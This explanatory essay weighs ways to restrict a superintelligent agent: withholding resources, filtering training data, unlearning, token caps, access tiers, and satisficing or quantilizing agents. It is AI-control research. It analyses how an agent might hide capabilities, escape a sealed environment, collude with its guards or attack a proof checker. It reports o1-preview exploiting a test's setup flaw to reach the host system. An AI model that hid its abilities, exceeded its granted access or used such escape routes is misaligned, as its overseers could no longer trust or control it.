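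Here the agent is safer because its owners have withheld something it needs to make the virus, so it would be just as safe if they asked it to make it and it tried. The protection lasts until the agent gets what it is missing another way, perhaps by persuading an employee or finding a flaw in its sealed environment. Carlsmith thinks the main difficulty is that an advanced AI could use "superhuman strategies", his term for ways of gaining power that people could not have thought of beforehand or could not recognise while they were happening. A laboratory can deliberately withhold only things whose uses it has imagined, such as network access.

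The agent may also have both the skill and the means but no instructions to use them. Not asking then gives no direct protection, but it can help indirectly, because demanding jobs tend to require access to resources and information. To run a company, an agent needs bank accounts, staff who follow its orders and a good deal of private information, none of which it needs to prove theorems. Carlsmith says that fully eliciting an AI's main beneficial capabilities requires giving it certain "affordances" (things it can act with), which makes it harder to close off dangerous options. A narrow job also reduces the risk that people gradually lose control by handing one institution after another to AI agents.

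A rule limiting what a laboratory asks its agents to do improves safety mostly when it leads the laboratory to give them less access and fewer resources. If the laboratory gives its agents an open network connection and a large budget in case they prove useful, and then asks only for theorems, the rule makes them very little safer.

Finally, the agent may be hiding the capability. This is worse than ordinary non-elicitation because the laboratory bases its plans on a false belief about what the agent can do. It might take poor scores on hacking tests as evidence that the agent can't cause serious harm, and then relax the security containing it. Better elicitation would make people safer in this case, at least during testing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends that tests meant to put an upper limit on risk use models without safety measures that suppress their capabilities.

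A laboratory that never wants to use its agent's hacking ability may still have to elicit it to know how strong its security needs to be. Carlsmith discusses this under "stress-testing", in which a team attacks the laboratory's own defences. To learn much about whether the agent could escape, the team needs abilities like the agent's and has to use them fully, which is dangerous if the team includes the agent. He suggests that if an escape would take five steps, testers could have the team attempt each step separately and make sure that success at any one of them does not make escape possible. This assumes that people know the five steps, which they may not if the agent uses superhuman strategies.

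An agent that admits to underperforming on a checkable task can prove it by doing the task properly, but an agent has no comparably easy way to prove that it has nothing to hide.

### Agents that do what nobody asked

Even a model much weaker than a superintelligent agent has used its abilities in a way nobody requested. *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a hacking test in which o1-preview had to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The target failed to start because of a bug. The model then exploited a mistake in the test's setup to access the system running the test, and got the text that way.

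OpenAI regarded this as benign troubleshooting. It also noted that when the model could not reach its goal as intended, it gathered more resources and used them in an unexpected way.

One incident is enough to refute the idea that an AI uses only the abilities people ask it to use, and only where and how they ask. It is weaker evidence about agents with narrow jobs. People had asked the model to hack something, and it broke into something they didn't expect, which doesn't show that an agent given only mathematics to do would start hacking.

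Testers could measure how often models do such things, but the results would be hard to interpret, because a completion rate depends on both how often a model tries and how often it succeeds. Suppose a new model completes an attack nobody requested in 30% of simulated runs, and an older model does so in 5%. The new model could have attempted the attack in about 30% of runs and nearly always succeeded, or attempted it every time and usually failed. It may be more inclined than the older model to make such attacks, or only better at them. The second possibility is almost as worrying for anyone relying on a use limit, since a superintelligent agent would be better still. But nobody can extrapolate a rate for superintelligent agents from two models, and agents might behave differently outside a simulation.

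The motive in the o1-preview incident was probably also different from that in a takeover, since the model seems to have been trying to finish its assigned task rather than displace humanity. The incident is still relevant to the theorem laboratory, because a narrow goal doesn't limit the methods an agent might use to reach it. An agent whose only goal is to have its proofs accepted could have a reason to attack the program that checks them.

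### When the request itself creates the danger

Asking less of some AI systems makes them less dangerous. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) considers language models that only predict text. Such a model has no plans of its own. People get useful work from it by "conditioning" it with a prompt, or sometimes further training, that makes useful text the most likely continuation. For example, they might have it predict what a good safety researcher would write.

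The danger depends on whose writing the model predicts. If somebody asks for an ordinary research paper, the model will probably predict a human author's writing. If they ask for a complete solution to the alignment problem, it may treat the solution as something only an AI could have written and predict that AI's writing, which will be hostile if the AI is hostile.

Some made-up numbers show how quickly this can happen. Suppose the model initially thinks that AIs write 1% of papers on the subject. If AI and human papers are equally likely to reach the requested quality, the chance that the author is an AI stays at 1%. But if one in ten AI papers would reach that quality and only one in 10,000 human papers would, the chance rises to about 91%.

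Hubinger and colleagues use this to argue for staying on what they call the "capability elicitation frontier", where people ask for work at the limit of what the model can do. Asking for more makes the model more likely to predict an AI author without improving its work. To find the limit, people could write a series of increasingly improbable requests, measure the quality of each response, and stop when the quality stops improving.

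As models improve, they can do harder tasks, but the range of tasks that are safe to request may not grow. As a fallback, Hubinger and colleagues consider accepting that it is unsafe to ask for anything better than a human would be likely to produce. They hope careful conditioning could raise this limit from what a typical person could do to the best that any conceivable person or group could do. They think conditioning cannot be safe beyond that, because asking for something no human society could produce practically guarantees that the model will predict an AI's output.

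This gives people a good reason to ask a predictor for less. The argument doesn't carry over directly to superintelligent agents, because an agent has its own aims before anyone asks it for anything. If the theorem laboratory's agent is hostile, it will still be hostile when it gets an easy theorem. It is also unclear how far the argument applies to current models. Companies now use reinforcement learning heavily, and Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether models still count as predictors after that training.

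The advice not to ask a system for more than it can do seems sensible for agents, though for a different reason. An agent given an impossible task may look for extra resources or try to cheat, so the laboratory would be taking a risk for a proof the agent could not produce.

### What limits do to an agent's incentives

An agent that could attempt a takeover might still prefer not to. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) and later essays, Carlsmith describes this as a choice between the agent's best plan for taking over and its best peaceful option. He assumes that the agent chooses rationally and is fairly good at judging its chances. Five factors then determine the choice:

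- **Satisfaction without takeover:** how much the agent values its best peaceful option.
- **Ambition:** how much it values the power it would have after a successful takeover.
- **Inhibition:** how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way.
- **Chance of success:** how likely it thinks its plan is to work.
- **Aversion to failure:** how much it dislikes the outcomes in which it tries and fails.

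Carlsmith illustrates a later version with an employee who is thinking of stealing $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she will have to live abroad under a false identity, which affects how much she wants the money. She may also dislike lying and stealing, fear prison, and be quite happy in her job.

Suppose, roughly, that the agent values a successful takeover at A, subtracts I for its dislike of the necessary steps, and values a failed attempt at F. If its chance of success is p, the expected value of an attempt is p(A − I) + (1 − p)F. The agent will make the attempt if this is more than S, the value of its best peaceful option. The table uses invented values of 100 for A, 10 for I and 0 for F.

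| Situation | Peaceful option (S) | Chance of success (p) | Value of an attempt | What the agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 60 | 80% | 72 | Takeover attempt |
| Limits that the agent doesn't mind | 60 | 30% | 27 | Peaceful option |
| The same limits, but the agent hates them | 20 | 30% | 27 | Takeover attempt |

Limits on how an agent is used work mainly by lowering the chance that a rebellion would succeed. They do little to change the agent's ambitions, though they can sometimes make its inhibitions matter more. If the only remaining ways to escape involve lying to the staff, for example, an agent that hates lying has another reason to stay. But the limits can also make cooperating less attractive to the agent. An agent that wants to design turbines but is only allowed to prove theorems has less to lose by rebelling than one that loves theorems.

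This is a particular problem for rules that limit what people may ask an agent to do. If the agent already has everything it needs to escape, banning requests for turbine designs barely affects its chance of escaping but may well make it less satisfied. Withholding network access may also annoy the agent, but it makes escape harder.

Carlsmith suggests making peaceful cooperation more attractive to an AI, perhaps by rewarding it with limited control of a secure group of computers or some say over what happens to future copies of itself. He admits that such rewards can conflict with restrictions on what the AI can do, since freedom and computing power would also help it take over. The AI must also believe the offer, which is difficult if its owners regularly deceive it in tests. And an AI that could easily seize the same rewards has little reason to cooperate in return for them.

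The balance changes when takeover is easy. An agent that is almost certain to succeed hardly needs to consider failure, and it has so many possible routes that it can probably find one its inhibitions don't rule out. Its choice then depends on whether it prefers the world after a takeover to its best peaceful option, and even a slight preference could be enough. Carlsmith thinks that many discussions of AI risk go wrong by considering only this situation. A limit that leaves the agent with a 30% chance of success is far from secure, but the agent then has to take failure seriously, and inhibitions that it could otherwise get around might hold.

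An agent could also misjudge its chances of rebelling successfully. If it attempts a hopeless rebellion and the laboratory catches it, people get evidence about its motives that they could not safely have got by giving it a real opportunity. If it is too pessimistic, it might stay peaceful even though it could have won. A laboratory would be unwise to rely on such mistakes from an agent that understands the world better than its owners do.

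### Whether only another superintelligent agent could stop one

How much a laboratory can lower the agent's chance of success depends partly on what it can use to guard the agent. In his 2024 notes, Carlsmith considers the claim that only another superintelligent agent can stop a superintelligent agent from having a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to let it take over the world.

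If the claim is true, it creates a problem for handling these agents. A laboratory can't have all of its superintelligent agents prove theorems, because at least one has to be a guard, and guarding is demanding work that the laboratory must be able to elicit reliably. The guard might also cooperate with the agent it is watching, and the two could take over together. Even if they never cooperated, people could lose out while the agents competed for power. Human safety would then depend on what the agents wanted, which limits were supposed to make less important.

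Carlsmith finds the claim worryingly plausible but doubts that it is clearly true. Non-agentic AI systems, tools simple enough for people to verify, or large numbers of somewhat weaker AIs might be able to do the guarding. Guarding may also be easier than attacking, since recognising an attack under way is usually easier than inventing one. Defence might have a natural advantage in some areas, such as computer security. Two superintelligent agents would need some way to coordinate if they wanted to cooperate, and people could try to monitor or remove their means of communication. He is also not sure that a superintelligent agent could take over today's world if it suddenly appeared, and the world may have better defences by the time anyone builds one.

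These are good reasons to doubt that the guard must itself be a superintelligent agent, but weaker reasons to think that people could manage without superhuman help. Carlsmith thinks they would need it. He expects that blocking superhuman strategies will take work of superhuman quality, ideally from AIs that people already have grounds to trust. He calls it "extremely dicey" to rely instead on AIs that might be working with the agent they guard. He thinks we should be very sceptical of any plan that depends on robustly restricting a full superintelligence without trusted superhuman help.

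For that reason he is most optimistic about restricting earlier, weaker AIs, which could help prepare for stronger ones. A laboratory that wants to handle a superintelligent agent should therefore have its guards ready before building it. Limits can make the agent safe only to the extent that those guards work.

### Mistakes that people can correct

People can usually recover from a failure to elicit good work, for instance by testing a poor solar cell and asking for a better one, but they get no second attempt after a successful takeover. Carlsmith points out in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) that they can't safely rehearse a takeover either. To test directly whether an agent would turn down a real chance to take over, people would have to give it that chance.

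A laboratory that limits its agent too strictly loses some useful work but can usually relax the limits later, whereas one that relaxes them too early might not be able to restore them. This asymmetry favours caution, although delay could do great harm if, say, the agent could have cured a common disease.

Carlsmith makes an exception for work on which people's safety depends. If an AI's research on preventing a takeover contains a serious mistake and people rely on it, some agent might take over as a result, even if the AI that did the research didn't intend that. Failing to elicit good research would then be as irreversible as failing to contain an agent. People could avoid this by checking the research properly before using it, but Carlsmith suspects that they will often use it without good grounds for confidence, which he calls a "cross-your-fingers" strategy.

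The exception for the few important jobs that other systems can't do could cover much of what a laboratory would want from a restricted agent, since safety research is an obvious candidate. The laboratory might then use its least trusted agent mainly for work in which an unnoticed mistake could be fatal.

Proving theorems is one of the better uses of such an agent because a simple program can check a proof. But people still have to decide what to prove. If they ask for a proof that their security software meets a specification, and the specification leaves out a way to escape, the checker will accept a valid proof even though the software does not contain the agent.

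## Limiting a built agent through its training, resources and access

The theorem laboratory can restrict what its agent learns in training, how much computing time and equipment it gets, and who may make which requests. These restrictions affect capabilities differently. A model that refuses questions about virology may still know the answers, in which case it has an unelicited capability. A model that never learned any virology has no such capability to elicit, although it may still be able to learn the subject.

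Removing a capability usually takes more work than restricting its use and is harder to reverse. The difficulty of reversing it can be an advantage if people might be tempted to restore the capability. The experiments on removal used language models with at most 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), so they are evidence about small and fairly weak systems. Most tested what a model knew about a subject, not whether it could act on that knowledge.

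### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Language models pick up most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. If a developer first removes text about a subject from the training data, the model may never learn it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology relevant to biological weapons. They measured the models' knowledge with questions that experts wrote to be harmless in themselves but close to the dangerous knowledge.

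The filter had two stages. A simple program checked each document against a list of suspicious terms and kept those with fewer than two, which made up more than 90% of the documents. A small language model then screened the rest, using less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more of the listed terms.

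O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). On questions where the models could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did about as well as chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects were not noticeably lower. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so the researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

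They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, which was more than ten times better than the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes unwanted material. Circuit breaking soon lost its effect even under further training on unrelated text, which did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

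These are good results for a filter that takes so little compute, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of what the models were originally trained on. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a large amount, and that anyone who can run a hundred steps of training can probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be the bigger obstacle, since the harmless questions and texts they used cost over $200,000 to produce. That may hold back a criminal, but a superintelligent agent might be able to write the material itself.

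The filtered models also did well when given a passage containing the answer, so an agent with a search engine could recover much of what the developer took out. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences resisted every attack the researchers tried. A laboratory that filters its training data therefore also has to control what the agent reads afterwards. Even then, the agent might work out some of the missing knowledge from what remains, as Bostrom worries an AI that sees only peptide chemistry could.

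Filtering may also not work for every capability. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text does not reliably make a model harder to provoke into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies that need no special knowledge. If so, it is much better suited to virology than to the skills an agent would need for a takeover. A developer could leave out manuals for particular computer systems, and leaving out descriptions of the laboratory's own security seems easy and worthwhile. But novels, histories and business letters are full of people planning, bargaining and deceiving one another, and it is hard to see how a developer could remove all of that and still end up with a superintelligent agent.

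More precise filters lose less of the useful material. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, because an otherwise harmless document can contain a few phrases that teach a model the unwanted subject. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French this way, from scraps of it in English texts. Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models big enough to be dangerous, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, in models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

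The largest of these models predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of about 30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical examination questions, and one of its answers described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". It lost a little ability in biology but no noticeable ability in more distant subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading model.

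Researchers disagree about how well filtering stands up to retraining. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that filtering may add little or no resistance once one accounts for how a model's parameters are set up. If that is right, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still started out ignorant, but a developer should not count on a copy staying ignorant once someone else can retrain it. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with active suppression, which means adjusting the model during pretraining to make it worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject. It reports that this makes the knowledge substantially harder to acquire later than filtering alone does, with limited damage to other abilities.

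### Stopping before the model learns to act

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further, and for agents this includes practice at long tasks with tools. A cautious developer could skip this practice. The model would keep what it had learned from text but would be less reliable over many steps, so its owners couldn't use it for most of the long projects people want agents to do.

Rathi and Radford believe that pretraining gives models their capabilities more or less indiscriminately and that later training makes those capabilities usable. If so, a developer who stops training early has a model whose abilities are largely dormant. The dispute between Yue and Wang leaves open how far this is true, but on either account someone with a copy of the model could finish the training later.

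If a model needs the extra training to make and carry out coherent plans, stopping early avoids the problem of handling a superintelligent agent, because the model is not yet an agent. But a model that can already make and carry out such plans keeps the ability that worried people, even if its training stops early.

### Unlearning what a model already knows

Unlearning methods try to make a trained model bad at one subject while keeping it good at the rest. This takes much less compute than training a new model on filtered data, and a developer can do it after discovering an unexpected capability. However, it is hard to tell whether the knowledge is gone. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) warns that a low score straight after unlearning can mean that the knowledge is only suppressed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI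 Model Risk Management* (2026) describes "persistent struggles" even among methods designed to withstand retraining.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran an experiment that distinguishes an absent capability from a suppressed one. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on both English and Korean text, until the two behaved almost identically. Judging by their outputs, neither model appeared able to use Korean.

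When the researchers gave both models up to 500 steps of training on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned the language far faster. Its knowledge of Korean had survived in some form its outputs did not reveal. The researchers also trained a randomly initialized network to imitate the same English-only model, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen any. They found the same pattern in arithmetic, where the models kept addition and subtraction but were supposed to lose multiplication and division.

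Two models can give the same answer to almost every question and still differ greatly in how much retraining they would need to gain a capability. To find out how much a model needs, a laboratory would have to try retraining a copy, and if that worked, the copy would have the ability the laboratory wanted to remove.

The experiment also suggests a remedy. Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to a model and then trained a fresh network to imitate the result. The fresh network learned the behaviour that the developers wanted and left most of the suppressed ability behind. Because training a whole new network is expensive, they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it by imitation. If θ stands for the parameters of the unlearned model and N for random noise, the damaged model has parameters

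(1 − α)θ + αβN

where β sets the strength of the noise and α sets how much of the old model to throw away. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1 the developer starts again from a random network. A higher α gave models that relearned more slowly but took longer to repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80% of the computing power, and somebody had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

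Those figures come from the language and arithmetic experiments. In a more realistic test, with a model of about 2 billion parameters and questions related to weapons, the method slowed relearning. But it also lowered scores on a broad test of knowledge by an average of 4.88%, and some rival methods balanced slower relearning against lost knowledge about as well. Lee and colleagues think they repaired that model with too little data. That is plausible, but testing it would require repeating the experiment with more data.

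Filtering still looks stronger than unlearning on its own. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing a standard unlearning method took training on about a thirteenth as much medical text as undoing token filtering. It is unclear how well any of these methods would work on a superintelligent agent. A new network trained to imitate an old model copies whatever behaviour the old model shows, so it could inherit an unwanted aim that had shaped the old model's ordinary answers. An agent that learns very quickly might also learn a missing subject sooner than these measurements suggest.

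### Rationing computing time, memory, tools and copies

After building an agent, a laboratory can still limit the agent's resources. Many current models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, so capping the number of reasoning tokens limits how much they can think about a problem. The laboratory can also cap the agent's running time, clear its memory between tasks, remove tools and limit how many copies run at once. None of these limits requires retraining, and the laboratory can change the token cap in an afternoon.

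A tight cap on attempts can greatly reduce a model's performance. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the base model scored 50 percentage points higher on OlympiadBench with 256 attempts, which take roughly 256 times as many tokens, than with one. A limit of one attempt per problem would have prevented that entire gain. Twenty passes through the training problems then raised the single-attempt score by ten percentage points, and the same limit would not have prevented any of that increase.

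The main weakness of caps is that they limit how much an agent uses, but what it can accomplish with that amount keeps changing. Suppose an agent could escape its sealed environment by finding a flaw, each try takes a certain number of tokens, and the tries are independent. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Agent | Tokens per try | Chance per try | Cap on tokens | Tries allowed | Chance of escape in one run |
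|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent, loose cap | 10,000 | 2% | 2,000,000 | 200 | 98% |
| Current agent, tight cap | 10,000 | 2% | 100,000 | 10 | 18% |
| Successor, same tight cap | 2,500 | 4% | 100,000 | 40 | 80% |
| Successor, tighter cap | 2,500 | 4% | 12,500 | 5 | 18% |

The tight cap reduces the chance of escape from near certainty to 18%. The successor needs a quarter of the tokens for each try and is twice as likely to succeed on each, so it escapes four times out of five under the same cap. To get back to 18%, the laboratory would have to cut the cap to an eighth. It would also have to know that the new agent was more efficient, which it might learn only by testing, and an agent that was holding back could make those tests misleading. Capping computing power instead of tokens would account for the extra computing power a larger model uses on each token, but better methods would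 still get more out of the same computing power.

The 18% chance of escape is for a single run, so the total risk grows with each run. If a laboratory gives its agent ten theorems, one per run, the chance that at least one run ends in an escape is about 87%. Clearing the agent's memory between runs does not lower this figure, because each run still has the same chance of escape. Running many copies also adds to the risk. A hundred copies with small budgets have a large budget in total, and if they can exchange messages, they may be able to divide up a job that is too long for any one of them. A cap is most effective when it covers the agent's total use, although such a cap would also limit how many theorems the laboratory gets.

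A small budget may do more good when someone is watching the agent. Under the tight cap, the current agent would usually fail ten times before its run ended, and a guard could notice each failure. The arithmetic above leaves out this chance of detection, so it would be too pessimistic if the laboratory stopped everything after the first suspicious command, and about right if failed attempts left no trace.

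Memory limits work best against plans that take weeks or months, because an agent that starts each task afresh has trouble keeping such a plan going. It could still leave itself notes in anything that survives from one task to the next, such as the library of proofs it has already written. Tool restrictions can also be worked around. A model that cannot run a program may be able to work through the program's steps in text, and losing the tool would then mainly increase the number of tokens it needs. Combining a tool restriction with a token cap therefore makes both more effective. Reasoning cannot replace some tools, such as a network connection or a laboratory bench.

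A cap blocks jobs that take too much effort, regardless of how dangerous they are, so the amount of useful work it rules out depends on how long the useful jobs are. If people want translations and summaries, they can set a cap far below what a serious attack would need. But the theorem laboratory presumably wants a superintelligent agent to prove theorems that nobody else can, and a cap is likely to rule those out first.

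### Task lists, refusals and classifiers

Limits on access restrict what people can ask the agent to do, without changing the agent or its resources. The simplest version is a list of permitted tasks. This takes little effort to impose, though people forgo any work that isn't on the list. But even harmless-sounding terms can permit harmful requests. If the list allows proving theorems, a user could ask for a proof that some input makes a certain banking program pay out money without a password. That is a mathematical statement, and the most natural proof would give the input. Users can also split a forbidden job into parts that each look innocent, then combine the answers themselves.

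For a model that serves the public, developers rely more on training it to refuse harmful requests and on classifiers, which are separate programs that check the requests, the answers or the model's internal activity and block anything that looks dangerous. Unlike filtering, these methods keep the model's knowledge available for legitimate work. They also block some legitimate requests and allow some harmful ones, since a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may ask similar questions. O'Brien and colleagues expect classifiers to prevent many attacks but not all of them, and Rathi and Radford note that people have found ways around even these defences that take few resources.

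These limits all assume that the danger comes from the user. The agent itself does the refusing, so an agent that wants to misuse its own abilities has no reason to refuse. A task list likewise restricts only the people who make requests.

Classifiers are a partial exception because they sit outside the agent. A classifier that reads an agent's commands could stop an attack that no user had asked for. But developers often build classifiers to catch dangerous topics in conversation, and an agent's plan may consist of a thousand ordinary commands that touch on none of them. Recognising such a plan is another instance of the guarding problem. If the strategy is superhuman in Carlsmith's sense, a classifier trained on attacks that people have thought of may well miss it.

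Permissions on the agent's own accounts restrict the agent itself. If the proof-writing agent has no email account, it can't send an email, whether at a user's request or on its own initiative, unless it finds a flaw to exploit. Under the computer security principle of least privilege, each user or program gets only the permissions its job requires. Developers who apply this principle only to their customers protect the public from misuse, but they get little protection from the agent unless they apply it to the agent as well.

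### Different permissions for different users

Developers have begun to offer the same model on different terms, because some capabilities are too dangerous to give to everyone but too useful to withhold entirely. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model with two levels of safeguards, under the names Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The same month, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and restricted the use of some of its cybersecurity functions.

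Arrangements like these make sense as protection against misuse. A hospital's security team can use the model to look for holes in its own systems, while a stranger who asks for the same help is refused. But the model has the same abilities in both cases, and limiting access to trusted customers doesn't protect against what it might do on its own initiative, because a customer can be trustworthy when the model isn't. The risk may even be higher with a trusted customer, since the model works there with fewer restrictions and perhaps better tools. The same is true inside the company that built the model, where staff commonly use it before anyone else does.

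O'Brien and colleagues mention that a developer could also separate users by filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model and keeping it in a database, which the model may consult only when it works for someone trusted. This exploits a weakness they found in filtering, which is that a filtered model can still use knowledge it reads. The restriction would apply to the model as well as the user, because during an ordinary user's session the model has neither the knowledge nor access to the database.

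*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) separates sensitive subjects within a single model. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to the network's main body for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, for example, the virology module always learns from it, the main body learns from it only some of the time, and the other modules stay switched off. After training, the operator can switch the virology module on for a vaccine laboratory and off for everyone else.

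The researchers tested GRAM on a model with 800 million parameters, using separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. With a module off, the model performed much like one trained without that subject. Filtering would require a separate training run for each of the sixteen possible combinations of subjects, while GRAM needs only one run in total. The modules also worked well together, unlike the small add-on adapters that the researchers compared them with.

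GRAM also has an advantage over filtering when the training text is poorly labelled. Nobody can label the whole web correctly, and a model still learns from any document the filter misses. Roland and colleagues tested this by labelling only half of their training text. With its modules off, GRAM did as well on the unwanted subjects as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training, compared with 85% for filtering. The researchers think that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text about it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), an earlier paper, also confined knowledge to chosen parameters. It reported a better balance than filtering between what a model kept and what it lost, but the method required some extra computing power.

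A ratio of 0.60 also shows that removal was incomplete, partly because a model can predict much of any scientific text from a general knowledge of English. The gap between wanted and unwanted subjects widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. However, the retraining test was mild, using about half a million tokens where O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million. Roland and colleagues tested the models only on predicting text, and not on practical tasks. They also do not know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they warn that some capabilities may be too entangled for any method to separate.

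The idea is interesting for handling superintelligent agents because a missing module limits the agent as well as the user. An agent could not use virology for its own purposes during a session with the virology module off. The operator must still keep the agent away from the controls that switch modules on. Entanglement is a more serious problem, because the abilities that matter most for a takeover are probably the entangled ones. A virology module is easy to imagine, but a module containing all of an agent's skill at long-term planning would include most of the agent.

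### How much there is to restrict in a superintelligent agent

We can also compare limits by which of an AI's properties they remove. An AI is hardest to control when it acts independently, does many kinds of tasks and does them very well. Systems with only one or two of these properties are much easier to control. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins expertly, but it has no other skills and takes no actions. A robotic lawnmower acts on its own but can only mow. Even a self-driving car better than any human driver would pose almost no risk of loss of control, because it could only drive.

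Sealed environments and withheld permissions reduce a system's autonomy, meaning its power to affect the world. Filtering and unlearning reduce its generality. To reduce intelligence, people can give an easy job to a weaker model, which is often sensible anyway because most requests don't need the best model. A laboratory with an ordinary model can use all of these methods freely and give up whichever property the job doesn't require.

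Limiting what an agent is good at is harder when the agent is superintelligent, because such an agent is by definition good at nearly everything. The laboratory can leave out a few subjects, but if it leaves out a great many, or makes the agent much less intelligent, it is again avoiding the problem by not building a superintelligent agent. A laboratory that wants to keep the agent has to get most of its protection from limiting the agent's power to affect the world. Resource caps and permissions do this directly, but they depend on barriers that the agent may understand better than its owners do.

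The table compares the main limits across three conditions that an unelicited capability can be in. It leaves out capabilities that the agent is hiding, which could be in any of the three. Hiding a capability makes it harder for the laboratory to judge whether a limit is working.

| Limit | Capability is dormant and needs more training | Agent has the skill but lacks the means | Agent has the skill and the means, but no instructions |
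|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Can remove the basis for it and slow later training | Too late for a skill already learned | Too late for a skill already learned |
| Stopping training early | Keeps it dormant until somebody resumes | Little effect | Little effect |
| Unlearning | Can make retraining slower, especially with distillation | May remove the skill or only suppress it | May remove the skill or only suppress it |
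| Switching off a module | Keeps the subject out of that session | Removes much of the knowledge while the module is off | Removes much of the knowledge while the module is off |
| Caps on tokens, time and copies | Can stop the agent from training itself | Work until the agent becomes more efficient or finds resources elsewhere | Put long tasks out of reach, but not short ones |
| Withholding tools and network access | Can stop the agent from training itself | Works while the barrier holds | Takes away the means, if done before the agent acts |
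| Refusals and classifiers | Little effect | Block many harmful users | Block many harmful users, and the agent only if a classifier recognises its plan |
| Task lists | Help if they spare the agent the extra training | Help if they lead the laboratory to keep withholding the means | No direct effect on the agent |
| User permissions without removal | Little effect | Limit who can request the skill | Limit who can request the skill, but not the agent's own use of it |

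## Asking an agent for less than its best

A laboratory can also limit how hard its agent searches for the best answer, without changing the agent's knowledge, tools or permissions. Capping computing time is a crude way to do this. A more careful way is to change how the agent chooses among the plans it finds.

A maximiser is an agent that always chooses the plan with the highest expected value on some measure. If the measure leaves out something people care about, the plan with the highest score may sacrifice it. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an AI that is tasked with making money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

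### When "good enough" is still extreme

The obvious alternative is a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected value reaches a set threshold. Suppose the theorem laboratory asks for a plan with at least a 95% chance of producing a valid proof. Working quietly on the problem has a 96% chance, and taking over every computer in the city has a 99.9% chance. A maximiser takes over the computers. A satisficer might do either, because both plans pass and the rule doesn't rank them. If the theorem is so hard that quiet work has a 50% chance, only the takeover passes of the two plans.

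Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer might even turn itself into a maximiser, because this may be the easiest way to reach its threshold if it can rewrite its own code. Armstrong added a reader's example to the argument. Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and ten if she turns the nine down. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, so her expected total is 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for ten and expect 9. Sally can therefore reach her threshold only by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

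Other readers objected that this depends on how one defines a satisficer. An agent that settles its whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the nine paperclips, though it would then be acting like a maximiser. An agent that values nine paperclips and ten equally has no reason to change, but Armstrong replied that this is just a maximiser with a ceiling on its score. Such an agent could still go to extremes to make sure it had nine paperclips, for instance by counting them over and over. These arguments don't prove that a satisficer will choose an extreme plan. It might prefer a modest one because it would provoke less opposition, but the threshold gives it no reason to avoid extreme ones.

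### Drawing at random from the better plans

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a different kind of agent that she called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. The quantilizer ranks these actions by estimated value and draws one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative weights. With q at 100%, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it acts more and more like a maximiser that considers only actions in the base distribution.

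The safety guarantee takes a few lines to derive. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. Actions below the cutoff get zero, and an action that straddles it gets something in between. So the quantilizer's probability of choosing any action a satisfies

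Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

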